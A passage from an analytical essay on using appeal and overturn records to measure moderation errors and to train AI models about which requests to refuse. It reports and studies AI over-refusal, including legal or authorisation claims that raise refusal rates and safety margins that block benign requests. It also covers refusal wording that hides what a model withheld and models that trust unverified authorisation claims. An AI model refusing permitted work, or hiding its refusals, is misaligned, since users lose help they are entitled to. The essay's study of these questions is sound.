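Neither ratio measures the share of bans that were mistaken. Overturns per ban would equal that share only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, but in late 2025 there were fewer than four appeals for every hundred bans. Overturns per appeal would equal it only if the people who appealed were representative of everyone banned. A smaller problem with that ratio is that Anthropic appears to count the appeals it received, not those it decided, so a backlog would make the ratio too low.

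Anthropic overturned 0.14% of bans in both late 2024 and early 2025, although it banned far fewer accounts in the second period. In the first half of 2026, it banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans, while appeals per ban hardly changed. Anthropic may have become less careful about whom it banned, its reviewers may have become more generous, or it may have reversed one large batch of mistaken bans. The totals are consistent with all three, and Anthropic publishes no explanation.

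Unlike a refusal, a ban also closes a whole account, often for reasons unrelated to any answer. Anthropic's listed reasons for bans include repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms of service. Someone who signed up from an unsupported location may never have had a request refused, and overturning that ban provides no evidence about how Claude should answer requests. Claude can also refuse a user many times without the user losing the account.

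Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives no count of refusals. Only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and the report's data cover moderation in those features. Its overview mentions account actions, detection systems and the blocking of web addresses in search results. The report describes Claude's training separately, as a protection that also applies to features outside the Act.

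### The cases nobody contests

Appeal records are subject to what researchers call the selective labels problem, which arises when the right answer is known only for cases that an earlier choice picked out. If doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans look worrying, the biopsies can't show how many cancers the scans missed. Similarly, reviewers judge only the refusals that users appeal, so the records can't show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

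A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $e$ be the share of all decisions that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrong decisions that users appeal, and $a_c$ the share of correct decisions that users appeal. Suppose for simplicity that reviewers never make a mistake. Then a fraction $e\,a_w$ of all decisions leads to a successful appeal and a fraction $(1-e)\,a_c$ leads to an unsuccessful one. If $v$ is the share of appeals that succeed, dividing one fraction by the other gives

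$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{a_w}{a_c}$$

The overturn rate $v$ therefore depends on both the error rate and the ratio $a_w/a_c$, which is how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong decision than a correct one. Published totals give $v$ but not this ratio.

For Anthropic's bans in late 2025, $v$ was about 3.3%. If wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones, about 0.3% of bans were mistaken. The figure rises to 3.3% if both groups were equally likely to appeal, and to 6.3% if wrongly banned users were half as likely. All three estimates fit the published numbers, though the highest is almost twenty times the lowest.

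The ratio is not always large. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, says that people who appeal usually believe they did nothing wrong and that blatant bad actors are unlikely to bother. But it also warns that a one-click appeal button attracts many people with little chance of success, while a long form puts people off, so a company can change its overturn rate by redesigning a form. And a banned spammer who runs a thousand accounts for profit may well appeal every ban automatically, while a student who loses one account may just open another.

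The two invented systems below each make 100,000 decisions. System A is far more accurate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 500 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 495 | 4,000 |
| Overturns per appeal | 50% | 4.8% |
| Overturns per decision | 0.5% | 0.2% |

System B makes twenty times as many mistakes but looks better on both ratios, because few of the people it wronged complained, while thousands of people with no valid grounds did.

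### Does a high overturn rate prove a bad system?

Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". By that measure, TikTok, which reversed 46.2% of complaints, would be far less accurate than YouTube, which reversed 9.6%.

Ranking YouTube and TikTok by the accuracy they report gives the opposite order from ranking them by overturn rate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the precision that eight platforms reported for their automated moderation in the same half-year. Precision is the share of a system's removals that were right. TikTok reported 97.6%. YouTube reported about 86% for user content, the lowest of the eight, and 96% for advertisements. If these figures are right, YouTube's automated removals were wrong more often than TikTok's. But the companies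 may calculate precision differently, and the figures leave out decisions made by people, so they don't prove that YouTube is worse, and the public data don't settle which ranking is right.

A high overturn rate can be a good sign. It may mean that users can easily explain what the first reviewer missed, or that the company readily admits mistakes. A policy change can also raise the rate. TSPA notes that companies often judge old cases by the new rules, so relaxing a rule leads to many successful appeals against decisions that were correct when the company made them.

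The 17.7 million reversals still matter, because in each case somebody had to complain before getting a post, a listing or an account back. A sudden rise like Anthropic's in early 2026 is also a good reason to read a sample of the cases. The rise alone doesn't show that the original decisions got worse.

### Does a low one prove a good system?

A low overturn rate is at least as hard to interpret. People may not know that they can appeal, or may expect to lose. Reviewers may uphold nearly every original decision. YouTube's 9.6% overturn rate may partly reflect hopeless complaints, since YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded ones. It may also be low because the threat of suspension deters people with good cases.

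The appeal process can also stop users from making their case. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission objected that Meta's process made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed or add supporting evidence. Meta denies breaching the law. If the Commission is right, reviewers upheld some wrong decisions because they never saw the argument against them.

Reviewers may also share the mistake they are supposed to catch. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that a platform's automated system and its appeal reviewers usually work from the same policy and training. If they all misread a rule in the same way, wrong removals stand and the overturn count stays low. Similarly, if an AI company's reviewers wrongly believed that its rules forbid all firmware analysis, they would reject every television owner's appeal, and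 none of those refusals would be counted as mistakes.

Nor does a falling overturn rate show improvement, because a company can lower it simply by granting fewer appeals.

### What overturns can prove

Although overturns are a bad estimate of how many decisions were wrong, they can still set a minimum. If reviewers reversed 1,700 bans because those bans were mistaken, at least 1,700 bans were mistaken, whatever happened to the people who never appealed. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, built a formal check on this idea. It uses five quantities:

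- $D$ is the number of decisions in a defined group, such as all automatic removals under one policy in one country in March.
- $F$ is the number of those decisions that were wrong, meaning inconsistent with the platform's own rule as applied to the evidence it had. Nobody can observe $F$ directly.
- $R$ is the number of those decisions that the platform reversed after an appeal.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the share of the reversals in $R$ that were not genuine admissions of error. The reviewer may have made a mistake, seen new evidence, applied a newer rule or restored something out of goodwill.
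- $b$ is the error budget, the share of wrong decisions that the platform said in advance it would tolerate. A 97% precision target gives an error budget of 3%.

Suppose first that every reversal is a genuine admission of error and that no decision appears twice. The reversed decisions are then a subset of the wrong ones, so $R$ can't exceed $F$. Now suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the reversals is not genuine. Removing them leaves $(1-\varepsilon)R$ reversals, each of a different wrong decision, and so

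$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R$$

The quantity on the right is the number of merits overturns. If the television owner won because of a receipt the model never saw, that overturn is part of $\varepsilon$.

Dividing the count by $D$ gives a share, $(1-\varepsilon)R/D$, and if that share is larger than $b$, the platform missed its target. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a platform that makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3%. If all the reversals are genuine, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong, so the platform missed its target.

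The platform might reply that many of those reversals were favours or mistakes. The break-even value of $\varepsilon$ shows how many there would have to be:

$$1 - \frac{bD}{R} = 1 - \frac{30{,}000}{47{,}000} \approx 36.2\%$$

The finding stands unless more than 36.2% of the successful appeals were not genuine admissions of error. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing this break-even value so readers can judge whether $\varepsilon$ could be that high, and they expect the margin will usually be comfortable. That seems doubtful for AI refusals, since many appeals would depend on facts the model couldn't see, such as who owns a device or who has permission to test a network. In some categories of request, well over a third of overturns could result from such facts rather than from an admission of error.

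Selection matters much less for this minimum than for an estimate. If only a few of the wronged users appeal, $R$ is small and the minimum is low but still valid. The check also works before all the appeals have come in. In the illustration, the platform passes 30,000 reversals when about 64% of its eventual total has arrived, while a platform heading for 150,000 reversals passes that number at 20%.

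The check can show only that a target was missed. If $(1-\varepsilon)R/D$ stays below the budget, the uncontested decisions could still be full of errors, which only a random audit would reveal. Sometimes the check can't detect a failure at all. If users can appeal only 2% of decisions, reversals can never exceed 2% of decisions, so the check can't show that a system exceeded a 3% budget, however bad the system is. Agarwal and colleagues want such results labelled uninformative so that no one mistakes them for a clean record.

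Single AI refusals are currently an extreme case of this. Anthropic's feedback button for mistaken blocks is close to what TSPA calls a disagreement report, which lets a user object but doesn't commit the company to reviewing the decision. Without rulings there are no reversals to count, so $R$ is zero and the inequality implies only that the number of false refusals is at least zero.

### The conditions

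The inequality is simple, but it depends on conditions that a company's records may not meet:

- Every reversal in $R$ must concern a decision in $D$.
- $R$ can include each decision only once.
- The reviewer must have used the same evidence, the same version of the rule and the same standard of judgment as the original decision. A company that restores content whenever its reviewers are in doubt doesn't meet this condition.
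- A genuine reversal must identify a decision that was wrong under that rule. The allowance $\varepsilon$ covers reversals that don't.
- For a verdict on the target, the company must have fixed $b$ before it saw the outcomes and must have meant it for this group of decisions. A long-run average or an aspiration isn't enough.

Agarwal and colleagues say the first thing to check is whether the records follow a cohort, a fixed group of decisions and all their later reversals. Most public reports instead use calendar totals, which count the decisions and reversals made in the same period. Suppose a company bans a million accounts in June in a faulty sweep. From July to December it bans another 100,000 and reverses 40,000 of the June bans. Its calendar totals for the second half of the year show 40 reversals for every 100 bans, even if it reversed none of the bans it made in those months.

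Agarwal and colleagues did not test the inequality on real records, and the million removals are an invented example. The inequality follows from its assumptions, so data could not refute it. But nobody has yet shown that a real platform can match its reversals to its decisions, put a limit on $\varepsilon$ and produce a target set independently of its appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that the check would be of little use if actual reversals stay far below companies' error budgets.

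### Why published totals don't qualify

TikTok's reports for late 2025 show how easy it is to misapply the check. Trujillo and colleagues report 258.69 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative against violations of its terms. Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or 2.75% of those actions. A precision of 97.6% means that only 2.4% of removals were wrong, so the appeals seem to contradict TikTok's own accuracy figure. The break-even $\varepsilon$ would be about 13%.

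This conclusion would be unsafe because the figures meet almost none of the conditions. Users have six months to complain, so a complaint that TikTok decided in July could concern a removal from February. The precision figure covers only automated removals, while the complaint total is broader. Some users probably won their complaints because they provided new evidence or because the rule had changed. TikTok also published the 97.6% figure as a measurement after the fact, without having set it as a target. The DSA requires platforms to report their accuracy but, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, doesn't require them to commit to a level in advance.

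The right denominator for the reversal rate is also unclear. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports about 112 million TikTok removals in the same half-year, perhaps a lower figure because the larger number includes measures short of removal. Dividing by 112 million would give a reversal rate of 6.4%. Platforms must also send the Commission's public database a separate statement of reasons for each action. TikTok sent 169.18 million statements for the same kind of action, which would give a rate of 4.2%.

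The number of decisions a platform reports should in principle match the number in the database, but for some platforms the two are far apart. YouTube reported 29.95 million own-initiative actions on user content, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database. For LinkedIn the numbers were 4.01 million and 150,000. Someone who can't establish how many decisions a company made is unlikely to be able to match each reversal to the original decision.

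The Commission's 165 million appeals combine many companies, policies and years, so they can't be used to test any one company's target. Anthropic's ban figures cover a single company, but they are totals for calendar periods and mix several grounds for banning, and Anthropic has published no target to compare them with. Even if all 42,000 overturns in early 2026 were correct and concerned bans from those months, we could conclude only that at least 0.37% of those bans were wrong.

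A company could also make the check circular by calculating its accuracy from its own appeal records. EU law doesn't specify how platforms must calculate "accuracy", and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on complaint. Appeal outcomes could then never show that the accuracy figure was wrong, and the platform could raise the figure by rejecting more complaints.

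### Appeals from one side

Moderation appeals can reveal both posts that were wrongly removed and posts that were wrongly left up. People whose posts were removed can appeal, and on some platforms so can people who reported a post that is still up. TSPA calls the second kind a reporter appeal. At Appeals Centre Europe, 39% of eligible disputes came from people or organisations who wanted the platform to remove something, and most of the rest came from people who wanted their own account or content back.

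Complaints about content left up allow a second minimum, this time on what a platform missed. Agarwal and colleagues take the same million removals and add 140,000 items that the platform left up at first and removed after confirmed reports. Recall is the share of all violating content that a system catches. Even if all million removals were correct, recall was at most

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 + 140{,}000} \approx 87.7\%$$

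so a 95% recall target was out of reach. This result has its own conditions. The million must include every removal of violating content in the group, by whatever route, and the 140,000 needs a discount, like $\varepsilon$, for corrections that weren't genuine.

A right to complain about content left up doesn't guarantee useful data. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, lists 161 appeals against decisions on earlier reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid.

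When an AI model helps with a harmful request, the people harmed mostly have no right to appeal. Users who get working attack code don't appeal, and the people whose computers it breaks into never saw the conversation and probably don't know that a model was involved. Some evidence of harmful compliance comes from users who report disturbing answers they didn't want, and from researchers who look for ways around safeguards, as Amazon's did with Claude Fable 5 in June. But because these reports come from people who disliked the answer or were looking for a failure, they provide little evidence of how often a model helps people who want help with something harmful.

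Suppose a developer loosens its cybersecurity classifier. Mistaken blocks fall from 1,000 a week to 400, while harmful answers rise from 10 to 100. If one mistaken block in ten leads to a successful appeal, overturns drop from 100 a week to 40. The harmful answers produce no appeals, so the classifier appears to have improved if judged by the appeal record alone. A developer who relied on that record would have reason to keep loosening the classifier or even switch it off, since that would reduce overturns to zero.

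## What each kind of overturned refusal teaches a model

When a company marks an appeal "overturned", it records only that the user got a different outcome the second time. This can happen for at least five reasons: the refusal was wrong under the existing rules, the user explained something new, the company checked who the user was, the company changed its rules, or the company gave in without deciding whether the refusal was right. Only the first reason shows that the model should have answered the original request as written. A developer who gives all five the same label will teach the model to answer some requests that it was right to refuse.

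Suppose the television owner's whole request was "Help me decompile this firmware", with the file attached. Each training record below pairs an input with two responses, one that helps and one that refuses, and marks the one that helps as better. The input depends on why the owner won the appeal.

| Why the owner won | Input paired with help | Label for the original words alone | Where the lesson belongs |
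|---|---|---|---|
| The rule already allowed it | The original request | Refusing was wrong | The model, or the classifier if it made the block |
| The owner explained the task | The request plus "I want to find the program that loads the adverts" | None, or "ask what the user wants" | The model |
| The company verified the owner | The request plus a verified status that only the company can set | None | An access setting |
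| The rule changed | The original request, dated after the change | Refusing was right before the change and wrong after it | The written rule, then the model |
| Goodwill or default | No record | None | Nowhere |

A reviewer can also grant an appeal by mistake, which is a separate problem.

### Refusals that were wrong from the start

If a refusal is overturned because the rule already allowed the request, the record is simple, but someone has to establish what the rule allowed. Anthropic has published a list of uses that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, such as breaking into systems by exploiting flaws or bypassing authentication, and benign uses that they shouldn't, such as reverse engineering malware. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that users may search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled binaries, because searching binaries is more often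 an attacker's technique.

Television firmware is a compiled binary. An owner who only wants to read what the advertising program does is probably within these rules, although neither document mentions the case. An owner who wants to find a security flaw so they can install their own software is asking for something Fable 5.1 is supposed to block. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for doing this and blocks it anyway. If a reviewer overturned both refusals because both owners were harmless, the developer would get a good label from the first case and a bad one from the second.

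The two requests are more useful together. If the developer trains the model to help with the first and refuse the second, the model can't fit both examples just by refusing less. It has to learn to distinguish reading a program from looking for a way to break into it.

### When an explanation wins the appeal

Now suppose the rule doesn't allow help based on the original message alone, because the file could come from anything, including someone else's door lock. The owner wins the appeal by explaining where the file came from. The company could easily attach the new outcome to the original message, because its logs store that message next to the refusal.

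Suppose 1,000 people send those words, and the company would help 600 of them and refuse 400 if it knew all the facts. Thirty of the 600 appeal, explain themselves and win. Pairing their original messages with help gives 30 comparisons in which help beat refusal and none in which it lost. If a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to this comparison alone, its best-fitting probability that help wins is the share of times it won, which is 100%, and fitting keeps pushing the two scores further apart. The right share was 60%, because the company would want to help only 600 of the 1,000 people. The trained model will help the other 400 as readily as the 600, because it receives the same words from all of them.

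Even a correct figure of 60% wouldn't settle whether to help. Let $p$ be the share of senders whom the company should help, and suppose that helping the wrong person does $k$ times as much damage as refusing the right one. Helping everyone who sends these words is then better than refusing them all only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > k$$

When $p$ is 60%, the left side is 1.5, so helping is justified if the two mistakes are equally bad. If misuse is 200 times as bad, $p$ has to exceed 99.5%. The company can't estimate $p$ from successful appeals, because nearly everyone who wins one is someone it should help.

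Keeping the explanation in the record avoids this mistake but can introduce another. If most of the winning appeals contain "I own this device" and most of the examples that end in refusal don't, the phrase predicts the right answer better than any detail about the firmware. The model can then do well in training by helping anyone who writes it. Paraphrasing might stop the model from depending on the exact words, but it would still learn to trust the claim. To prevent that, the developer needs some examples where the user claims ownership and the model should refuse, and others where the user doesn't claim it and the model should help.

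A model can learn more safely from appeals that explain the task than from appeals that make claims about the user. "I want to find the program that loads the adverts" limits what a good answer contains, so a liar who writes it gets directions to an advertising program. A claim like "I own this television" doesn't limit the answer, so someone who lies about it gets the same help as an owner.

### Claims that nobody can check

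An unverifiable claim can still be evidence, and its weight depends on how much more often honest users make it than dishonest ones. In the example, 600 senders deserve help and 400 don't, so the odds that a sender deserves help start at 1.5. If half of the 600 mention owning the device and only a tenth of the 400 do, the claim multiplies the odds by five, to 7.5, and about 88% of the people who make it deserve help. Once word spreads that the claim works, nine in ten of both groups may make it. The share of claimants who deserve help then falls back to 60%, but a model trained on labels from the earlier period still learns to trust the claim.

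Current models don't seem to weigh claims in anything like this way. The legal claims that Kucherenko and colleagues tested had very different effects depending on the model and the language. Each model had to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs from 200 Swiss criminal judgments. The table shows the percentage each model refused, first without the supreme court claim and then with it.

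| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8 → 69.0 | 1.4 → 3.9 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| French | 12.5 → 23.4 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| German | 25.6 → 28.5 | 0.8 → 2.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

Gemma hardly refused these paragraphs, but on 1,000 harmless English test prompts about subjects such as violence and crime, Gemma, Llama and Apertus all refused significantly more often with the legal claims. Qwen refused only 21 of these prompts without a claim and changed little with one. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite legal claim than after a sentence telling them to ignore their restrictions. A good reason to distrust a court's lawyer wouldn't be much stronger in French than in German, so Apertus was probably reacting to the wording. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that harmless legal requests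 lie close to the boundary that safety training creates and that the claim pushes them over it, but they don't establish the mechanism.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found something similar in cybersecurity. Their 2,390 prompts came from students defending live systems in a US college competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rephrased the prompts to remove the mention, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The mention itself therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, though students may also have mentioned authorisation more often when a task looked risky. Campbell and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation,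 that a justification may mark the request as sensitive or that the models may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised.

Models can also be too trusting. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

The model could ask what the user means instead of guessing. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He would have preferred it to say what it thought he meant and check whether that was right. Another user advised, "Ask what somebody means." The professionals described assessing suicide risk in steps. They ask about a plan, then the means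 to carry it out, then earlier attempts, and become more concerned with each yes.

For the firmware request, a reviewer could therefore mark asking a question as better than either refusing or helping fully. The question should be about the task, since "Do you own this device?" mostly prompts people to say yes. Six users are too few to show how common the preference is, and Tang and colleagues didn't test whether asking leads to better decisions. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent working on its own may have nobody to ask mid-task.

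### Changes for one user

If an appeal succeeded because the company verified the account owner, the company should change a setting on that account rather than train the model on the appeal. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk security techniques differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and the request contains neither fact. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the clearest example so far of separating what a model has learned from what a user may do with it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic can therefore give a vetted researcher more help without teaching the model anything about the researcher's wording.

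This works when a classifier blocked the request. If the model refused, it needs a signal that the user is verified, and training examples that include that signal. The signal has to reach the model through a channel that users can't write to, because otherwise the model can't distinguish it from a user's unverified claim.

In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) proposed a setting for reclaimed language that needed no identity check. Reclaimed words began as insults, but the insulted group now uses them for itself, and toxicity filters often flag them wrongly. The researchers gave a chatbot's filter two thresholds for the estimated probability that a text is toxic. The user saw all replies scoring below 0.35 and none scoring 0.7 or higher. For replies in between, the system named the flagged phrase, asked whether the user wanted to see the reply, and then asked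 whether to filter similar replies in future.

Chien and colleagues tried this with 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind and analysed the results for 27. The volunteers chose to see the flagged reply every time and adjusted the filter for future messages in 68.3% of cases. The filter was triggered 2.4 times per conversation on average, compared with 4.8 with a single fixed threshold, and the average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100. However, the volunteers found it hard to change what the chatbot produced. They were all coworkers of the researchers, and the pilot collected no demographic data, so it can't show whether the setting helps groups whose language is misjudged by filters.

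Users can reasonably set their own limit for offensive words because they are the ones who will read them. Cybersecurity needs verification as well as a user setting, because a working attack on someone else's television harms a person who never agreed to that setting. Chien and colleagues also hoped that users' choices could help correct the bias in toxicity scores. That would turn personal settings into labels for everyone, and a person's willingness to read a word doesn't show that the filter misjudged it for other readers.

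### Rule changes and goodwill

If the owner won because the company changed its rule, the refusal was correct when the model made it. The company should revise the written rule first and then produce training data from it. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules separating allowed content from content to block, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, built new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. Then it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends.

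Unlike learning from appeals one at a time, this order lets the developer write examples from a rule, which can cover people who never complained, such as patients who gave up after Fable 5 wouldn't interpret their lab results. The developer also has to find older examples that teach the previous rule and relabel or remove them, or the model will train on examples of both rules.

A rule change can also be mistaken for an improvement in accuracy. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", partly because the model may now look for vulnerabilities. Later in the announcement, Anthropic gives roughly 60% as the drop in all interventions per Claude Code session. These are different measures. If the old rule forbade searching for vulnerabilities, blocking a search was correct, and allowing it now reduces interventions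 without correcting a mistake.

Goodwill overturns need no training record. A company might restore the television owner's access because the complaint was going viral, or because nobody reviewed it before a deadline. The default rulings at Appeals Centre Europe, which users won because the platform sent no content, also fall into this category. If many goodwill overturns involve the same subject, someone should properly review a sample of the original refusals, and any labels should come from that review.

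### The safety margin

Some refusals are hard to classify because Anthropic blocks some requests it believes are harmless. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign use such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. Because classifiers miss some dangerous requests, Anthropic adds a safety margin by also blocking requests that look even slightly like them. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and kept a wide one for Fable 5.1.

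The inequality above implies that if misuse is hundreds of times worse than a mistaken block, it can be right to refuse a request that is 99% likely to be harmless. Refusing such requests also leaves a safety margin, so a user who tricks the classifier slightly may get only a harmless answer that it would normally have withheld.

A successful appeal against such a block arguably doesn't show an error, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign". A reviewer who asked only whether the user was harmless would grant almost every one of these appeals. If each grant moved the boundary, appeals would gradually remove the margin without anyone having decided that it was too wide.

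On the other view, every block of a harmless request is a mistake, though one the company has chosen to accept. Anthropic says in its list that the classifiers are not intended to block benign uses, and that the blocks that do occur are likely "false positives as part of the safety margin". The margin exists because the classifier can't distinguish some harmless requests from harmful ones, and a better classifier would let more of the harmless ones through.

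A classifier that screens requests can give each one a score, and the developer chooses the score above which requests are blocked. A successful appeal can show that a request was harmless, which makes it a useful label for training the classifier to score requests. It doesn't show where the cut-off should be, because that depends on how many harmful requests the developer is willing to miss. After retraining, the developer should reset the cut-off so that the classifier catches as large a share of harmful test requests as before. If the new scores separate harmful from harmless requests better, fewer harmless ones will be blocked. A reviewer applying the current rule should still uphold a block that the developer's safety margin was meant to produce, but any count of how the margin affects users should include that block.

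Appeals in the low-risk dual-use group are harder to label. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it does "still block a large fraction" of them. A reviewer can't tell from that whether a particular scan of a public system should have been allowed. Appeals in this group can't produce reliable labels until the company writes a more precise rule.

### Partial answers

Besides helping, refusing or asking, a model can give whatever part of the answer is safe, as OpenAI has trained its models to do. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) first describe a weakness in training that depends on judging the user's intent. They gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered fully when the prompt read like an engineering problem and refused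 when the wording sounded more suspicious.

Their method, safe completion, scores the answer instead. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1. The reward $r$ is

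$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose the television's owner asks for help removing the adverts, and the rule allows reading the firmware but not defeating its lock. The scores here are invented. An answer that does everything might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains how to unpack the file and find the advertising program, but leaves the lock alone, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. An appeal could provide a more precise lesson because the reviewer can decide which parts of the answer the model should have given, without judging the whole request good or bad.

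Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The versions differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe completions. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where they scored more than one point higher on average on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%.

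GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained this way, was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could do moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

The helpfulness scores may overstate how much safe completions reduce false refusals, because warnings and alternatives earn credit even though a user with a legitimate request may not want them. For example, GPT-5 withheld every number in its reply to the pyrotechnics prompt and suggested asking the manufacturer, which is still a refusal for a licensed fireworks technician.

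Partial answers can also hide refusals. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed called soft refusals "camouflage" and preferred blunt ones because she could tell when they were happening. A model that gives a partial answer should therefore state what it left out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, which may make it easier to see what the model won't do.

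### What upheld appeals can teach

Developers should keep the appeals that users lose. An upheld refusal can be a confirmed example of a correct refusal, on a request close enough to the boundary that someone contested it. If a reviewer lets one owner read the firmware but upholds the refusal to help another search it for flaws, the model has to be trained on both appeals to learn the difference.

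Refusals upheld on appeal can also correct the lesson that a user's claim is enough to justify a request. Suppose someone writes "I own this television" and asks for a tool that takes over any television of the same model. The reviewer upholds the refusal because the tool would work on other people's televisions. If the claim stays in the training record, the model gets an example in which owning the device didn't justify providing the tool.

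A refusal can be right and still badly worded. Li and colleagues found that most of their 16 models justified refusals mainly by calling the request wrong or harmful, and rarely by citing the company's policy or the model's own limits. A user who appeals may be objecting to the accusation as much as to the decision. The developer can pair two refusals of the same request and mark the less accusing one as better, which changes the tone without changing what the model refuses. One of Tang's interviewees preferred how the companion app Replika refuses, which is to apologise and say it is still learning how to talk about the topic. That wording is kinder, but if the real reason is a rule, it misleads the user and gives them nothing to appeal against.

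Reviewers uphold refusals for different reasons too, and the developer should record which one applied. If the owner lost because they sent no receipt, the record shows only that they didn't prove their case. If the reviewer upheld a block because the request fell within the safety margin, the request was probably harmless. Labelling it harmful would teach the classifier to score harmless requests as dangerous, and the next version would need another margin on top of the old margin.

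## Learning from appeals on which reviewers disagree

Reviewers make mistakes, and two competent reviewers may decide the same appeal differently. A label on which they disagree is a contested label. People can disagree even about whether a response is a refusal. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three researchers used written guidelines to sort 50 model responses into refusals and non-refusals. Agreement between any two of them ranged from 82% to 90%. They weren't judging whether the model should have refused, which is the harder question in an appeal.

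### Slips, unclear rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains why people disagree over safety labels. Some disagreements are slips, as when a labeller who should judge only the AI's response also judges the user's request. Others come from an unclear rule, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. People also hold different values and disagree about what counts as harm. A company can reduce slips with training and quality checks, and rewrite an unclear rule. If values differ, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow, or whether it should accommodate several.

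The television owner's appeal could run into any of these problems. Suppose the rule allows people to read firmware but not to break its protection. A reviewer who denies the appeal after opening the wrong file has made a slip. If the firmware is encrypted with a key that anyone can find online, reviewers may disagree about whether decrypting it breaks the protection, because the rule doesn't cover that case. And if the rule requires them to weigh the owner's benefit against the risk to other people, they may understand it and still weigh the two differently.

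Majority voting works well against occasional mistakes by reviewers. If three reviewers each make mistakes on 10% of appeals, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But voting works badly when reviewers disagree because the rule is unclear. Suppose 60% of the company's reviewers think the rule allows unscrambling and 40% think it doesn't. A random panel of three will follow the minority reading 35% of the time, so some identical requests will get opposite labels. A panel of a hundred would almost always follow the more popular reading, but that reading may not be what the company meant.

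When reviewers disagree because their values differ, a majority vote records one side's answer and discards the disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, suggests that this makes models too confident on the cases where they should be least certain. The evidence comes from one dataset with three labellers per post, and a 2–1 split might only mean that one person misread the post.

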